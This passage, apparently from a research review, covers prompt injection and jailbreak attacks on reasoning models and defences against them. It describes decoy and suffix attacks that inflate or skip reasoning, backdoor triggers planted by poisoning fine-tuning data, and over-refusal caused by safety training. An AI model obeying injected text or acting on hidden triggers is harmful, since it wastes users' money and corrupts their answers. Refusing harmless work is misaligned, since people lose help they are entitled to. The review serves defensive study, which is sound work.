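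Anthropic does not explain the browser result in the Opus 5 card. Reasoning may have led Opus 4.8 to accept injections it would otherwise have ignored, as seems to have happened with Gemini. Or the attacks may work better with thinking on because the professional red-teamers developed them mainly against models in that mode.

Opus 4.6 showed a similar effect on a tool-use benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. With 100 attempts, attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time with thinking off and 21.7% with it on. Anthropic said that it was still investigating, although it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses. It also said that thinking had made earlier Claude models more robust, but some tests in the same system card show the opposite. With Sonnet 4.5, thinking raised the success rate per attempt from 19.0% to 41.8% in computer use and from 16.2% to 20.5% in the browser. With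 Opus 4.8, thinking lowered the success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark from 14.4% to 9.6%.

The Opus 4.6 rows aren't comparable with the later coding and browser results. Opus 4.6's 0% in coding came from an older attacker, and Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker against Opus 4.6 and other past models. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both faced the stronger attacker, so the improvement between them is more meaningful. But Gray Swan didn't train that attacker against either model, and one trained against Opus 5 might succeed considerably more often.

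Newer models aren't always more robust. Opus 4.8 was worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting prompt injection in coding and computer use. Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as a better trade-off because it less often mistakes harmless text for an injection.

### Many attempts and added safeguards

Even when few attempts succeed overall, an agent can be very vulnerable in a few scenarios. With thinking on, about 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts against Opus 5 succeeded (0.54%), all in a single scenario. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, 7% of coding attempts succeeded, but 17 of the 40 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, practically all of them would have been broken. An attacker who can rehearse on a copy of the agent needs to find only one scenario that works, though Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely know the exact setup and risk detection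 if they keep trying.

Anthropic's products add two main safeguards: probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Anthropic calls this combination auto mode. The figures below are for Opus 4.8 with thinking on.

| Setting | Safeguard | Success per attempt, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probes | 7.0% → 2.1% |
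| Computer use | Probes | 7.1% → 5.1% |
| Browser | Auto mode | 31.5% → 0.08% |

The browser figure of 0.08% is one success in 1,290 attempts. The settings differ, so the table doesn't isolate what the classifier adds. Still, a check on the agent's actions can catch decisions that it makes only while reasoning. In the browser, safeguards mattered far more than whether thinking was on, but this comparison doesn't show how well they would hold up against attacks designed to evade them.

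Press accounts often fail to distinguish these conditions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injections succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, but that result was with auto mode. The model alone followed about 4% of the injections. VentureBeat contrasted Opus 4.6's 0% in coding with 17.8% in computer use "with extended thinking enabled". The computer-use rate was 20.0% with thinking off, so the contrast doesn't show that thinking made the model more vulnerable.

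Comparisons between system cards may also get harder. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a feature that can pass a blocked request to Opus 4.8, so the results describe the product as people use it, which can involve two models.

### How other companies compare

Gray Swan built a newer benchmark with British and American government institutes and several AI developers. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on many models. All the models had thinking on, so the results can't show what thinking contributes. Anthropic gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

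| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The Claude models had no added safeguards, while the others ran on their public services, which may have had some. That should, if anything, favour Anthropic's competitors. But Anthropic chose which benchmark to report, and results on one benchmark are a poor guide to results on others. For example, Mythos 5 had the best result Anthropic had yet seen on an external Gray Swan benchmark, but without safeguards it followed 29.7% of the injections in the browser test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on the newer Gray Swan benchmark but followed only 0.93% of the injections in the browser test.

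According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 card is unusual in reporting injection results separately for each setting. Without similar breakdowns for GPT and Gemini agents, we can't tell whether thinking helps them in one setting and hurts them in another, as it did with Opus 4.8.

### Training agents to ignore injections

Developers can also train a model specifically against injections, but the model may learn to distrust everything a tool returns. In an example from *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to change a password and finish the job without further help. The original model found the verification code through its tools and completed the change. A model trained against injections stopped and asked the user for the code.

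RAISED tries to avoid this by teaching the model to act as if the injection weren't there. A frozen copy of the model first invents tasks, including many that require following legitimate guidance from a tool, and solves them. It then writes injections to add to the tool outputs. A second copy learns to predict the same next tokens as the frozen copy did, even when its own input contains an injection. Training minimises

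Σᵢ KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities for token i given the clean text, and pᵢ is the second copy's set given either the clean or the injected text. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. Using clean text some of the time keeps the model's ordinary behaviour from drifting.

The table gives results for Gemma-4-12B on AgentDojo. PromptGuard 2 is a filter that looks for injections, and SecAlign++ trains a model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to the injected one.

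| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

RAISED stopped about as many attacks as SecAlign++ while leaving the agent more useful. The difference in usefulness was larger on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose outside material can include instructions the agent must follow. With no attack present, Gemma completed 60.0% of AgentDyn tasks after RAISED and 45.6% after SecAlign++, compared with 61.7% for the original model. RAISED also lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 11.7% to 0.5% for a Nemotron model and from 5.8% to 0.9% for Qwen3.8-27B.

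RAISED trains the agent to carry on with the user's task instead of relying on it to reason correctly about an injection, so the chain of thought may have less of a conflict to resolve. But Dhouib and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that the 1% figure may not hold against adaptive ones.

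## Can added text make a model think too much, too little or wrongly?

A prompt injection can waste an agent's computation, stop it from thinking or spoil its answer without making it do anything forbidden. The attacker wants to cause expense, delay or error, whereas Chain-of-Thought Hijacking uses long puzzles to get harmful content. The injected text may contain nothing that a safety filter would recognise as harmful, and if the answer stays correct, the user may never notice the attack.

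### Decoy problems

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid decoy problems in web pages and documents that an application retrieves. The model solves the decoy in its chain of thought before answering the user's question. Models tended to ignore a decoy if they had no plausible reason to solve it, so the injected text also includes an instruction to make a trivial change to the answer that depends on the decoy's solution, such as including a particular word.

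An easier problem can be a better decoy than a harder one. Three early reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a Sudoku, but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models think longest when they can check many small steps and go back after an error. Most of their tests used Markov decision processes, in which the model calculates the long-run value of moving between a few states with given rewards.

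A general-purpose decoy raised o1's average chain of thought from 570 to 7,150 tokens on one set of factual questions and from 160 to 7,440 on another. These are 13-fold and 46-fold increases, but the decoy added about 7,000 tokens both times. The second ratio is larger mainly because o1 normally uses so few tokens on those questions. The decoy raised GPT-5's average on the first set from 560 to 3,610 tokens, and a decoy written to fit the surrounding page raised it to 15,500 in a smaller test.

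The answers mostly stayed correct. On the first set of questions, o1's accuracy went from 91% to 95% and GPT-5's from 84% to 80%. Some losses were larger on stories that require several steps of inference. For example, Claude 3.7's accuracy on murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, a drop of seven questions out of 50.

### What the extra thinking costs

Providers generally charge for thinking tokens as output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. As an illustration, not a test result for that model, suppose an attack lengthens the thinking behind one answer from 1,000 tokens to 18,000:

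1,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.04

18,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.72

The attack adds 68 cents per answer, or $68,000 over 100,000 answers. If users pay a flat subscription, the company running the application bears this cost. Long responses can also delay other users' requests.

### Extra work inside the question

A decoy fails if the model recognises it as irrelevant. *ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by encoding some letters of the question itself as numbers, which the model has to decode. The paper compared this method with an OverThink decoy on a set of programming problems. Each table cell gives the average response length in tokens, then accuracy.

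| Model | No attack | OverThink decoy | ExtendAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 757, 97.6% | 787, 98.8% | 1,928, 98.2% |
| o3-mini | 822, 93.3% | 9,096, 95.7% | 3,039, 95.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 2,892, 95.1% | 9,855, 75.0% | 4,780, 97.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3,361, 98.2% | 6,925, 70.1% | 5,472, 97.6% |

The decoy had almost no effect on o3, but it distracted the two open models so much that they got many answers wrong. On a harder programming test, it cut QwQ's accuracy from 66.7% to 15.3%. Kumar and colleagues got different results, but they mostly tested other models, on questions about a text. The same decoy may be easier to notice in some applications than in others.

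ExtendAttack also depends on a note that explains the code. Without the note, Qwen3-32B's responses on the harder test averaged 5,347 tokens, almost the same as the 5,340 with no attack. Zhu, Liu and colleagues think the model guessed the missing letters from context instead of decoding them.

With white-box access, an attacker can search directly for text that prolongs thinking. Si, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs*, optimised a ten-token suffix for each question. The search favours long responses and words such as "Wait" that start a new line of reasoning. It also minimises

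average over positions t of [pₜ(end of thinking) + pₜ(end of answer)]

where pₜ is the probability that the model produces that marker at position t. On school mathematics problems, the suffixes lengthened the chain of thought from 574 to 1,914 tokens for DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama model and from 169 to 1,531 for its 7B Qwen model. Total output grew less, by factors of about 2.5 and 3.6, because the answers got shorter. Accuracy rose from 70% to 92% and from 82% to 88% on 50 questions, so some of the extra thinking may have been useful.

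### Newer models and possible defences

Kumar and colleagues later tested coding agents, including some based on 2026 models. The table shows the effect of putting decoys in skill files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of task.

| Agent | Reasoning tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 186 → 795 | 2,657 → 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 225 → 622 | 2,495 → 10,545 |
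| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | 722 → 9,175 | 182 → 389 |

All three agents still passed every test of their code. Codex and Claude Code did little extra reasoning, but their output roughly quadrupled as they wrote extra files to solve the decoys. A limit on reasoning alone would therefore leave much of the added output unrestricted.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5 used 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, and GPT-5 used 3,610, compared with 2,180 for o3-mini. But o1, which is older than o3-mini, used 7,150. All three OpenAI models used about the same number of tokens without the attack, so their results don't show a steady trend.

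Results for other attacks also depend on who ran the test. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports that its attack produced 6.5 to 7 times as much reasoning as ordinary questions did, in tests that included three commercial reasoning models. When Kumar and colleagues tried that attack on o1 to compare it with their own, reasoning rose only from about 920 to 1,100 tokens.

Three filters designed to catch unsafe prompts or injections didn't flag OverThink's decoys. Paraphrasing the retrieved text worked better, cutting reasoning under the general-purpose decoy from 3,710 tokens to 250. This was fewer than the 540 used with no attack, but accuracy was 50% instead of the normal 60%. Kumar and colleagues also suggest setting the thinking budget from the user's question alone, so that untrusted text can't raise it.

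### Making a model skip its thinking

The "think less" attack on o1 shortened the chain of thought, but other attacks can remove it. Many open models put their thinking between two markers. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues inserted an empty pair of these markers after the user's question. Seven open models then skipped their thinking at least 90% of the time, and their accuracy on competition mathematics fell by about 80% in relative terms. Developers use the same kind of empty block to turn thinking off in Qwen3, so the danger is that an attacker could insert one.

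An outside attacker usually can't insert these markers, so the researchers developed two versions of an attack called Breaking of Thought. In the trained version, the attacker poisons the data used to fine-tune a model. The researchers used 400 examples, 40% of which paired a trigger phrase with an empty chain of thought. On 500 mathematics problems, the trigger made all eight models skip their thinking at least 97% of the time. They nearly always thought normally without it. Accuracy fell by 22% to 34% in relative terms for seven of the models, and by at least 70% for all eight on harder competition problems. *BadThink* (2025) and *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) instead use trained triggers to prolong thinking.

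The untrained version leaves the weights alone and searches for a suffix that minimises

−log p(start of thinking, end of thinking | question + suffix)

This is nearly the reverse of the excessive reasoning attack, because it makes the end marker more likely instead of less. With white-box access, it succeeded on 86% to 100% of the 500 problems, depending on the model. Suffixes developed on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B Qwen models also worked against the 32B version on 75% of the problems. But the attacker has to know the markers, and Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't currently apply to closed models such as o1.

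Their proposed fix resembles Qi and colleagues' method for deepening refusals. They trained the 1.5B model on examples that start to skip the thinking but then do it. This cut the attack success rate from 100% to 71.2% for inserted markers and to 76.8% for suffixes, but only to 98.2% for the trained version.

A developer can use the same weakness to save computation. In Monitoring of Thought, GPT-4o-mini reads the chain every 200 tokens and inserts the end marker once the reasoning seems sufficient. This shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek's distilled models by 55% to 74% without reducing their accuracy. The average cost, including the monitor's, fell by about half. When the monitor instead stopped chains that looked unsafe, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 34.5% to 0.3% for the 32B model. The requests in this test were all harmful, so the result doesn't show how often the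 monitor would interrupt harmless reasoning.

In a related failure called reasoning interruption, the model thinks but never answers. *Process or Result?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 could stop and return an empty answer when it received its own earlier reasoning as a new prompt. This happened with some mathematical word problems but rarely with plain arithmetic. *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) developed shorter prompts to cause the same failure. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found differences between the official R1 and unofficial deployments, so both the model's training and how a provider runs it may matter.

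### Irrelevant sentences

Added text can also make a model answer incorrectly. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead reasoning models on any mathematics problem. Searching on R1 would have been slow and expensive, so they searched on the weaker DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o added text to 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, with up to 20 attempts on each, and misled V3 on 574 of them. Of these altered problems, 114 also led R1 to a wrong answer. A manual check found that the added text had changed the meaning of about 40% of the problems, so many of the wrong answers weren't real errors.

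The researchers took three general triggers from the successful cases: a piece of financial advice, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They tried each on 225 new problems. The error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5% for R1 and from about 2.8% to 8% for DeepSeek's distilled 32B model.

This tripling counts an attack on a problem as successful if any of the three triggers works, which gives the attacker extra chances. Individually, the advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, the cat fact by 1.0 and the suggested answer by 2.0. The cat fact therefore had no measurable effect on R1, although the paper's abstract says it more than doubles the chance of an error. Si and colleagues also tried the cat fact on two smaller distilled models, and accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points.

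The most effective trigger proposes an answer, so it isn't really irrelevant. On one geometry problem, R1 used 2,346 tokens without the trigger and answered 61. When the prompt suggested that the answer might be around 175, R1 used 16,420 tokens, found contradictions and answered 175. Across the tests, 16.2% of R1's responses and 9.9% of o1's were at least twice as long with a trigger, though some of these increases could be due to chance.

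### Disturbing the chain itself

Reasoning models cope well with many disruptions in the middle of their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the chains of thought of nine open models on problems all nine could solve. The seven interventions included random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a false mathematical fact and a paraphrase of the reasoning so far. They intervened at five points in each chain and sampled eight continuations, counting the model as robust if most were correct.

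The models nearly always recovered, although the smallest did worst and early interventions did more damage. For example, when a passage about slavery appeared in a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote that the passage was irrelevant and continued. This is consistent with the results on misleading sentences, because Rajeev and colleagues searched for text that worked, whereas these interventions weren't optimised against the models.

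Recovery often took extra computation. The Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning chain by 54% for DeepSeek's distilled 14B model and by 167% for QwQ-32B. The average increase across models was over 200%, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus raised it considerably. That model's chains became about five times as long even after a correct added step.

Paraphrasing had the most consistent effect on accuracy, even though it preserved the meaning. About 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains expressed doubt, compared with 8% after a paraphrase. Most of the distilled models' chains also became about 60% shorter. Adding "Wait" after an intervention often improved recovery slightly. The improvement was 20.5 percentage points when an unrelated line of reasoning appeared early in a logic problem. The word can prompt a model to reconsider, even though it may be a poor sign that the model is doing so.

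A model that can recover from mistakes in its chain of thought may still follow harmful instructions placed there. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted jailbreak prompts into models' thoughts and found that the smallest model in each family was the most robust.

### Which failures come from reasoning training?

Excessive thinking is the failure most plausibly linked to rewards for correct answers. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models may think at length even about 2 + 3. Under a reward that checks only correctness, a right answer scores 1 whether it takes 1,000 tokens or 18,000. A developer could instead use

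reward = c − λL

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the length in tokens and λ is the price per token. With λ = 0.00001, the two correct answers would score 0.99 and 0.82, so training would favour the shorter one.

None of these attack studies compared models trained with and without a length penalty, so this explanation is an inference. A penalty also wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a model could still mistake a decoy for part of its task and solve it, and ExtendAttack makes the task itself longer. Training that discourages long chains of thought might also remove some of the doubt that helps models recover from errors.

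Breaking of Thought has a different cause. It exploits the markers around the chain of thought, so it affects models that use them, but its methods of poisoning training data and optimising suffixes also work on ordinary language models. Attackers can make ordinary models waste computation too. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes earlier attacks that keep a model writing by suppressing the token that ends its output, and others that trigger long series of tool calls.

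Irrelevant text was also a problem before reasoning models. *Cutting Through the Noise* (2024) showed that adding irrelevant variables to mathematical word problems misled language models. Rajeev and colleagues found their triggers by searching on V3, which isn't a reasoning model. Only about a fifth of the altered problems that misled V3 also misled R1. Reasoning may have helped R1 ignore the added text, but the text may also have been less effective on R1 because the search had tailored it to V3.

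## Can a model be trained to reason its way to safe answers?

Reasoning training affects safety mostly by accident, but developers can also train models to reason about safety in their chain of thought. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning models, and other researchers have since found ways to do it with open models that require fewer resources. Most of these methods greatly reduce the success of known jailbreaks. They also tend to make models refuse harmless requests more often, and few researchers have tested them against attackers who adapt to the defense.

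### Deliberative alignment

A chat model normally has to infer its developer's rules from examples of good and bad answers. As OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains, even earlier methods based on written rules used them only to label training data, and the model never saw the text. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, taught the text itself to OpenAI's o-series models in five steps:

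1. Start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it a request along with the policy for that kind of request, such as the one on self-harm, and tell it to cite the relevant parts in its chain of thought.
3. Have a judge, another reasoning model that can see the policy, score each chain and answer several times. Keep the examples whose lowest score is still high, because a single reading can miss a fault.
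4. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them.
5. Apply reinforcement learning, with the judge scoring new answers against the policy.

In the last step, the judge doesn't see the chain of thought, because rewarding chains that look good might teach the model to write deceptive ones.

In one example, a user asked in a simple cipher how to take payments the police couldn't trace, and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, the model decoded the request, identified the trick and recalled the rule against helping with wrongdoing. It then refused.

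The table compares three of the resulting models with GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought. Higher scores are better. The first row measures safety against the most effective 10% of jailbreaks for each request, and the other rows measure willingness to answer harmless requests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
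| Harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Translating or editing text the user supplied | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

In late 2024, models rarely improved on both kinds of test. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, scored 0.94 on XSTest but only 0.05 on StrongREJECT. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

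In an experiment on a variant of o1-mini, Guan and colleagues put safety data in the fine-tuning stage, the reinforcement learning stage, both or neither. Using it in both stages worked best against jailbreaks, and using it in only one gave intermediate results. However, the safety training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The improvement of o1 over GPT-4o on such requests may therefore have come from something else, such as better general reasoning.

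These tests also used a fixed set of jailbreaks. In OpenAI's later experiments, an automated attacker that could freely reword requests got past o1's refusals within a few attempts.

According to Hoang and colleagues, OpenAI has since used the method for gpt-oss and GPT-5. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to their base models, which suggests the training may not fully replace what the models learned before it.

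### Imitating careful refusals

Researchers outside OpenAI have mostly worked with models that refuse few harmful requests to begin with, such as the ones DeepSeek distilled from R1. The simplest way to make them safer is to fine-tune them on safety reasoning data, like the examples from *STAR-1* (2025) that restored most of s1.1's refusals.

As with s1.1, this works less well on disguised requests. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, retrained DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model on STAR-1. The attack success rate fell from 51.0% to 8.0% on HarmBench's plain requests, but only from 45.4% to 28.1% on a set of jailbreaks.

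They blame a "snowball effect", in which a small mistake early in the reasoning chain grows until the model complies, or a small doubt about a harmless request grows until it refuses. A model trained only on flawless chains has not been trained to recover from these errors. They had GPT-4o rate each step of the chain for harm from 1 to 5. In chains that began safely and ended in a harmful answer, the average rating rose from below 1.5 to above 4.

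This rise is weak evidence for a snowball effect, because the researchers selected chains that began safely and ended badly, so the rating had to go up. The slope could also be gradual only because it is an average, which would climb steadily even if each chain turned harmful suddenly but at a different point.

The training method doesn't depend on this explanation. AdvChain takes a safe reasoning chain for a harmful request and inserts a passage in which the model starts to justify complying, followed by one in which it catches the mistake. For harmless requests, it inserts an unnecessary worry and then a correction. The training set has 800 examples of the first kind and 200 of the second. AdvChain resembles Qi and colleagues' method for deepening refusals, except that the model recovers within its reasoning chain.

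To test recovery, the researchers started each model's chain with reasoning that had already turned towards compliance. The original 7B model then gave a harmful answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 54.7% after STAR-1 and 9.3% after AdvChain. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 30.0%, 12.7% and 8.7%. Zhu, Wu and colleagues call this attack adaptive, but they based the openings on the original 7B model's chains and didn't adjust them to each defence. The openings also closely resemble AdvChain's training data, so the test favours AdvChain.

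### Deciding before thinking

Several studies found that models refuse more reliably with thinking off. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this finding to train the thinking version. Its method, PreSafe, first records which requests a safer model refuses, which can be the same model with thinking off. A small classifier learns to predict these decisions, then labels a larger set of requests with a probability of refusal.

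The researchers add an extra layer to the reasoning model and train it to match that probability, using the model's activations on the prompt before the chain of thought begins. This training also adjusts the model itself, so its activations come to indicate more clearly whether to refuse. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without a chain of thought and to think as usual about harmless ones. The researchers discard the extra layer after training, so the model runs at its normal speed.

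The training data consisted of about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests, all generated by GPT-5. Across six models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1%. On the harder WildJailbreak prompts, it fell from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8%.

The early signal accounts for much of this improvement. With fine-tuning alone, the distilled 7B model still failed on 53.6% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 18.8% with the full method. But an early decision depends on the model's first reading of the prompt, so the method would probably help less when the harm is hard to find.

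### Rewarding safe reasoning

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use reinforcement learning instead of relying on imitation. After a brief warm-up on 100 prompts from STAR-1, the model answers harmful requests and earns the sum of four rewards:

- The chain of thought assesses whether the request is safe.
- Neither the chain nor the answer contains harmful material.
- The answer agrees with the assessment in the chain.
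- The refusal offers some useful, safe advice.

The researchers call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns the scores. The reward for avoiding harmful material mattered most. Without it, the 7B model scored 66.4% for safety on WildJailbreak, compared with 98.4% with the full method.

Sun and colleagues also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a benchmark that covers reasoning as well as answers, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of reasoning chains that handled the risk properly rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. The second increase is less surprising because the training directly rewarded the model for writing assessments of risk.

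### Refusing for the wrong reasons

A model can earn a high safety reward without learning to recognise harm. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found two shortcuts. A model can refuse when the prompt has the usual template (the markers and standard text that software adds around a user's message) or when the prompt contains a suspicious word, such as "exploit".

Researchers followed a model through GRPO training. In the first 40 steps, it grew more dependent on the template. Over the next 60, this dependence shrank but over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that the model had started relying on keywords instead. By then, its rewards were close to the maximum, so they provided little signal for learning a better rule.

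DeShortcut-Align targets each shortcut separately. To find the keywords, it masks one word of a request at a time and measures how much the probability of the refusal changes. GPT-4o then writes harmless requests that use the most influential words, and the training data pair these with helpful answers. To make the model depend less on the template, DeShortcut-Align blocks the model's attention to the template and trains it to produce the same safe answer.

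Each part of the training serves a different purpose. For the distilled 7B model trained with GRPO, leaving out the harmless requests raised over-refusal from 31.0% to 70.0%. Without the template training, removing the template reduced safety by an average of 12.9 percentage points instead of 3.6. Protection against a missing template matters mainly for open-weight models, since users of a company's service usually can't remove the template.

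### What the gains cost

The studies of AdvChain, PreSafe, SAVeR² and DeShortcut-Align all tested DeepSeek's distilled 7B Qwen model. The table shows the model's attack success rate on two sets of harmful requests, its over-refusal rate and its average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests, before and after training.

| Training | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
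| STAR-1, in AdvChain's tests | 45.1% → 6.0% | 26.0% → 17.3% | 16.8% → 42.0% | – |
| AdvChain | 45.1% → 2.0% | 26.0% → 9.0% | 16.8% → 18.0% | 60.6% → 59.7% |
| PreSafe | 66.0% → 5.4% | 64.4% → 18.8% | 4.0% → 11.4% | little change |
| STAR-1, in SAVeR²'s tests | 49.8% → 1.1% | 46.8% → 10.4% | 4.7% → 35.0% | 65.5% → 61.5% |
| SAVeR² | 49.8% → 0.4% | 46.8% → 1.6% | 4.7% → 47.7% | 65.5% → 64.8% |
| SAVeR² with over-refusal training | 49.8% → 3.5% | 46.8% → 4.4% | 4.7% → 22.3% | – |
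| DeShortcut-Align (GRPO) | 64.9% → 1.4% | 54.8% → 2.8% | 1.7% → 31.0% | 67.7% → 65.8% |

The studies used different judges, prompt versions and accuracy tests, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The untrained model's attack success rate on StrongREJECT ranges from 45% to 66% across studies.

Every method increased over-refusal on this model, which fits Ri and colleagues' finding that defences mostly add refusals. AdvChain increased it the least. Some of its advantage over STAR-1 may come from the harmless requests in its training data, and the corrections in the chain may matter less.

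PreSafe's 11.4% refusal rate is worse than it looks because Chen and colleagues tested ordinary instructions, while the other studies used harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A model that refuses one ordinary instruction in nine would frustrate its users. On Qwen3-4B, though, PreSafe reduced such refusals from 16.8% to 10.4%.

SAVeR²'s main safety results match those of the version that refused almost half of harmless requests. Adding harmless requests to the training data cut that refusal rate to 22.3% and made the model only slightly less safe. DeShortcut-Align's reported 58% reduction in over-refusal is relative to plain GRPO training, which produced a rate of 74.3%. The original model's rate was only 1.7%.

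### The safety tax

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name, and Sun and colleagues define it as

tax = max(0, accuracy before safety training − accuracy after it)

In their tests, STAR-1 lowered the average accuracy of the distilled 1.5B, 7B and 14B models by between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points. SAVeR² lowered the 7B model's average by 0.7 points and raised the other two by 1.5 and 0.5 points. Small differences mean little because one of the five tests is a competition with 30 problems, where a single answer changes the score on that test by 3.3 points.

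SAVeR² limits the tax by training on safety and reasoning together and comparing their gradients, the directions in which each would change the weights. Let s be the safety gradient and r the reasoning gradient. If s · r is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces s with

s − (s · r / |r|²) r

For example, if r = (1, 0) and s = (−0.6, 0.8), then s · r = −0.6. The correction removes the part of s that opposes reasoning, leaving a safety gradient of (0, 0.8).

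The correction is guaranteed to protect reasoning from the safety update only for very small steps, and only on the kinds of problem used to compute r. Removing it lowered the 7B model's score from 93.1% to 90.6% on a set of mathematics problems and from 33.7% to 32.5% on a programming test. The original model scored 39.8% on the programming test, so even the full method lost about six points. The training data also included mathematics and code, and this extra practice may have offset some losses. The claim that SAVeR² eliminates the tax is therefore too strong, although the tax was small on average.

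DeShortcut-Align lowered the 7B model's score by 1.9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 3.3, but raised the 14B model's by 1.7, with almost all of that gain coming from a test of general knowledge. Plain GRPO lowered the three models' scores by 3.9, 4.0 and 0.9 points. These results suggest that the loss depends heavily on the training method and is usually a few points at most. Over-refusal is the larger problem for these models.

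### Making disguised and plain requests look alike

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to a plain prompt and a disguised version of it. A model that refuses a plain request for help with a crime should then also refuse when the user claims to be writing a lesson about it. For prompt injection, the two prompts are the same task with and without the injected instruction, and the model learns to carry on with the task.

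*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two versions of consistency training. The output-level version records the original model's chain of thought and answer to a plain prompt, then fine-tunes the model to write the same text in response to a disguised version of that prompt. The training text can run to thousands of tokens.

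The activation-level version ignores what the model writes. The two prompts usually share only about six tokens at the end, such as the markers that close the user's message and open the model's chain. Training minimises the difference between the activations at those tokens:

Σ over layers and shared tokens of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ is the original model's activation and h is the activation of the model being trained. The trained model therefore starts reasoning in almost the same internal state as if it had read the plain request. Like PreSafe, this method acts before the chain of thought begins, but it needs no labels or classifier. It can't teach a model to refuse a plain request that the original model would have answered, so it suits models that already refuse well.

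### What happens when the attacker learns too

Shah and colleagues trained five models on about 100 pairs each, plus 100 harmless instructions. They tested the models first with fixed jailbreak templates, then with a separate attacker trained with GRPO against each model and defence. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a jailbreak, received the target's response and its score, and tried again. It was trained on 15 harmful requests, then tested on those and 85 new ones, with 40 attempts at each. The table gives the attack success rate with fixed templates, then with the trained attacker.

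| Model | No defence | Output-level | Activation-level |
|---|---|---|---|
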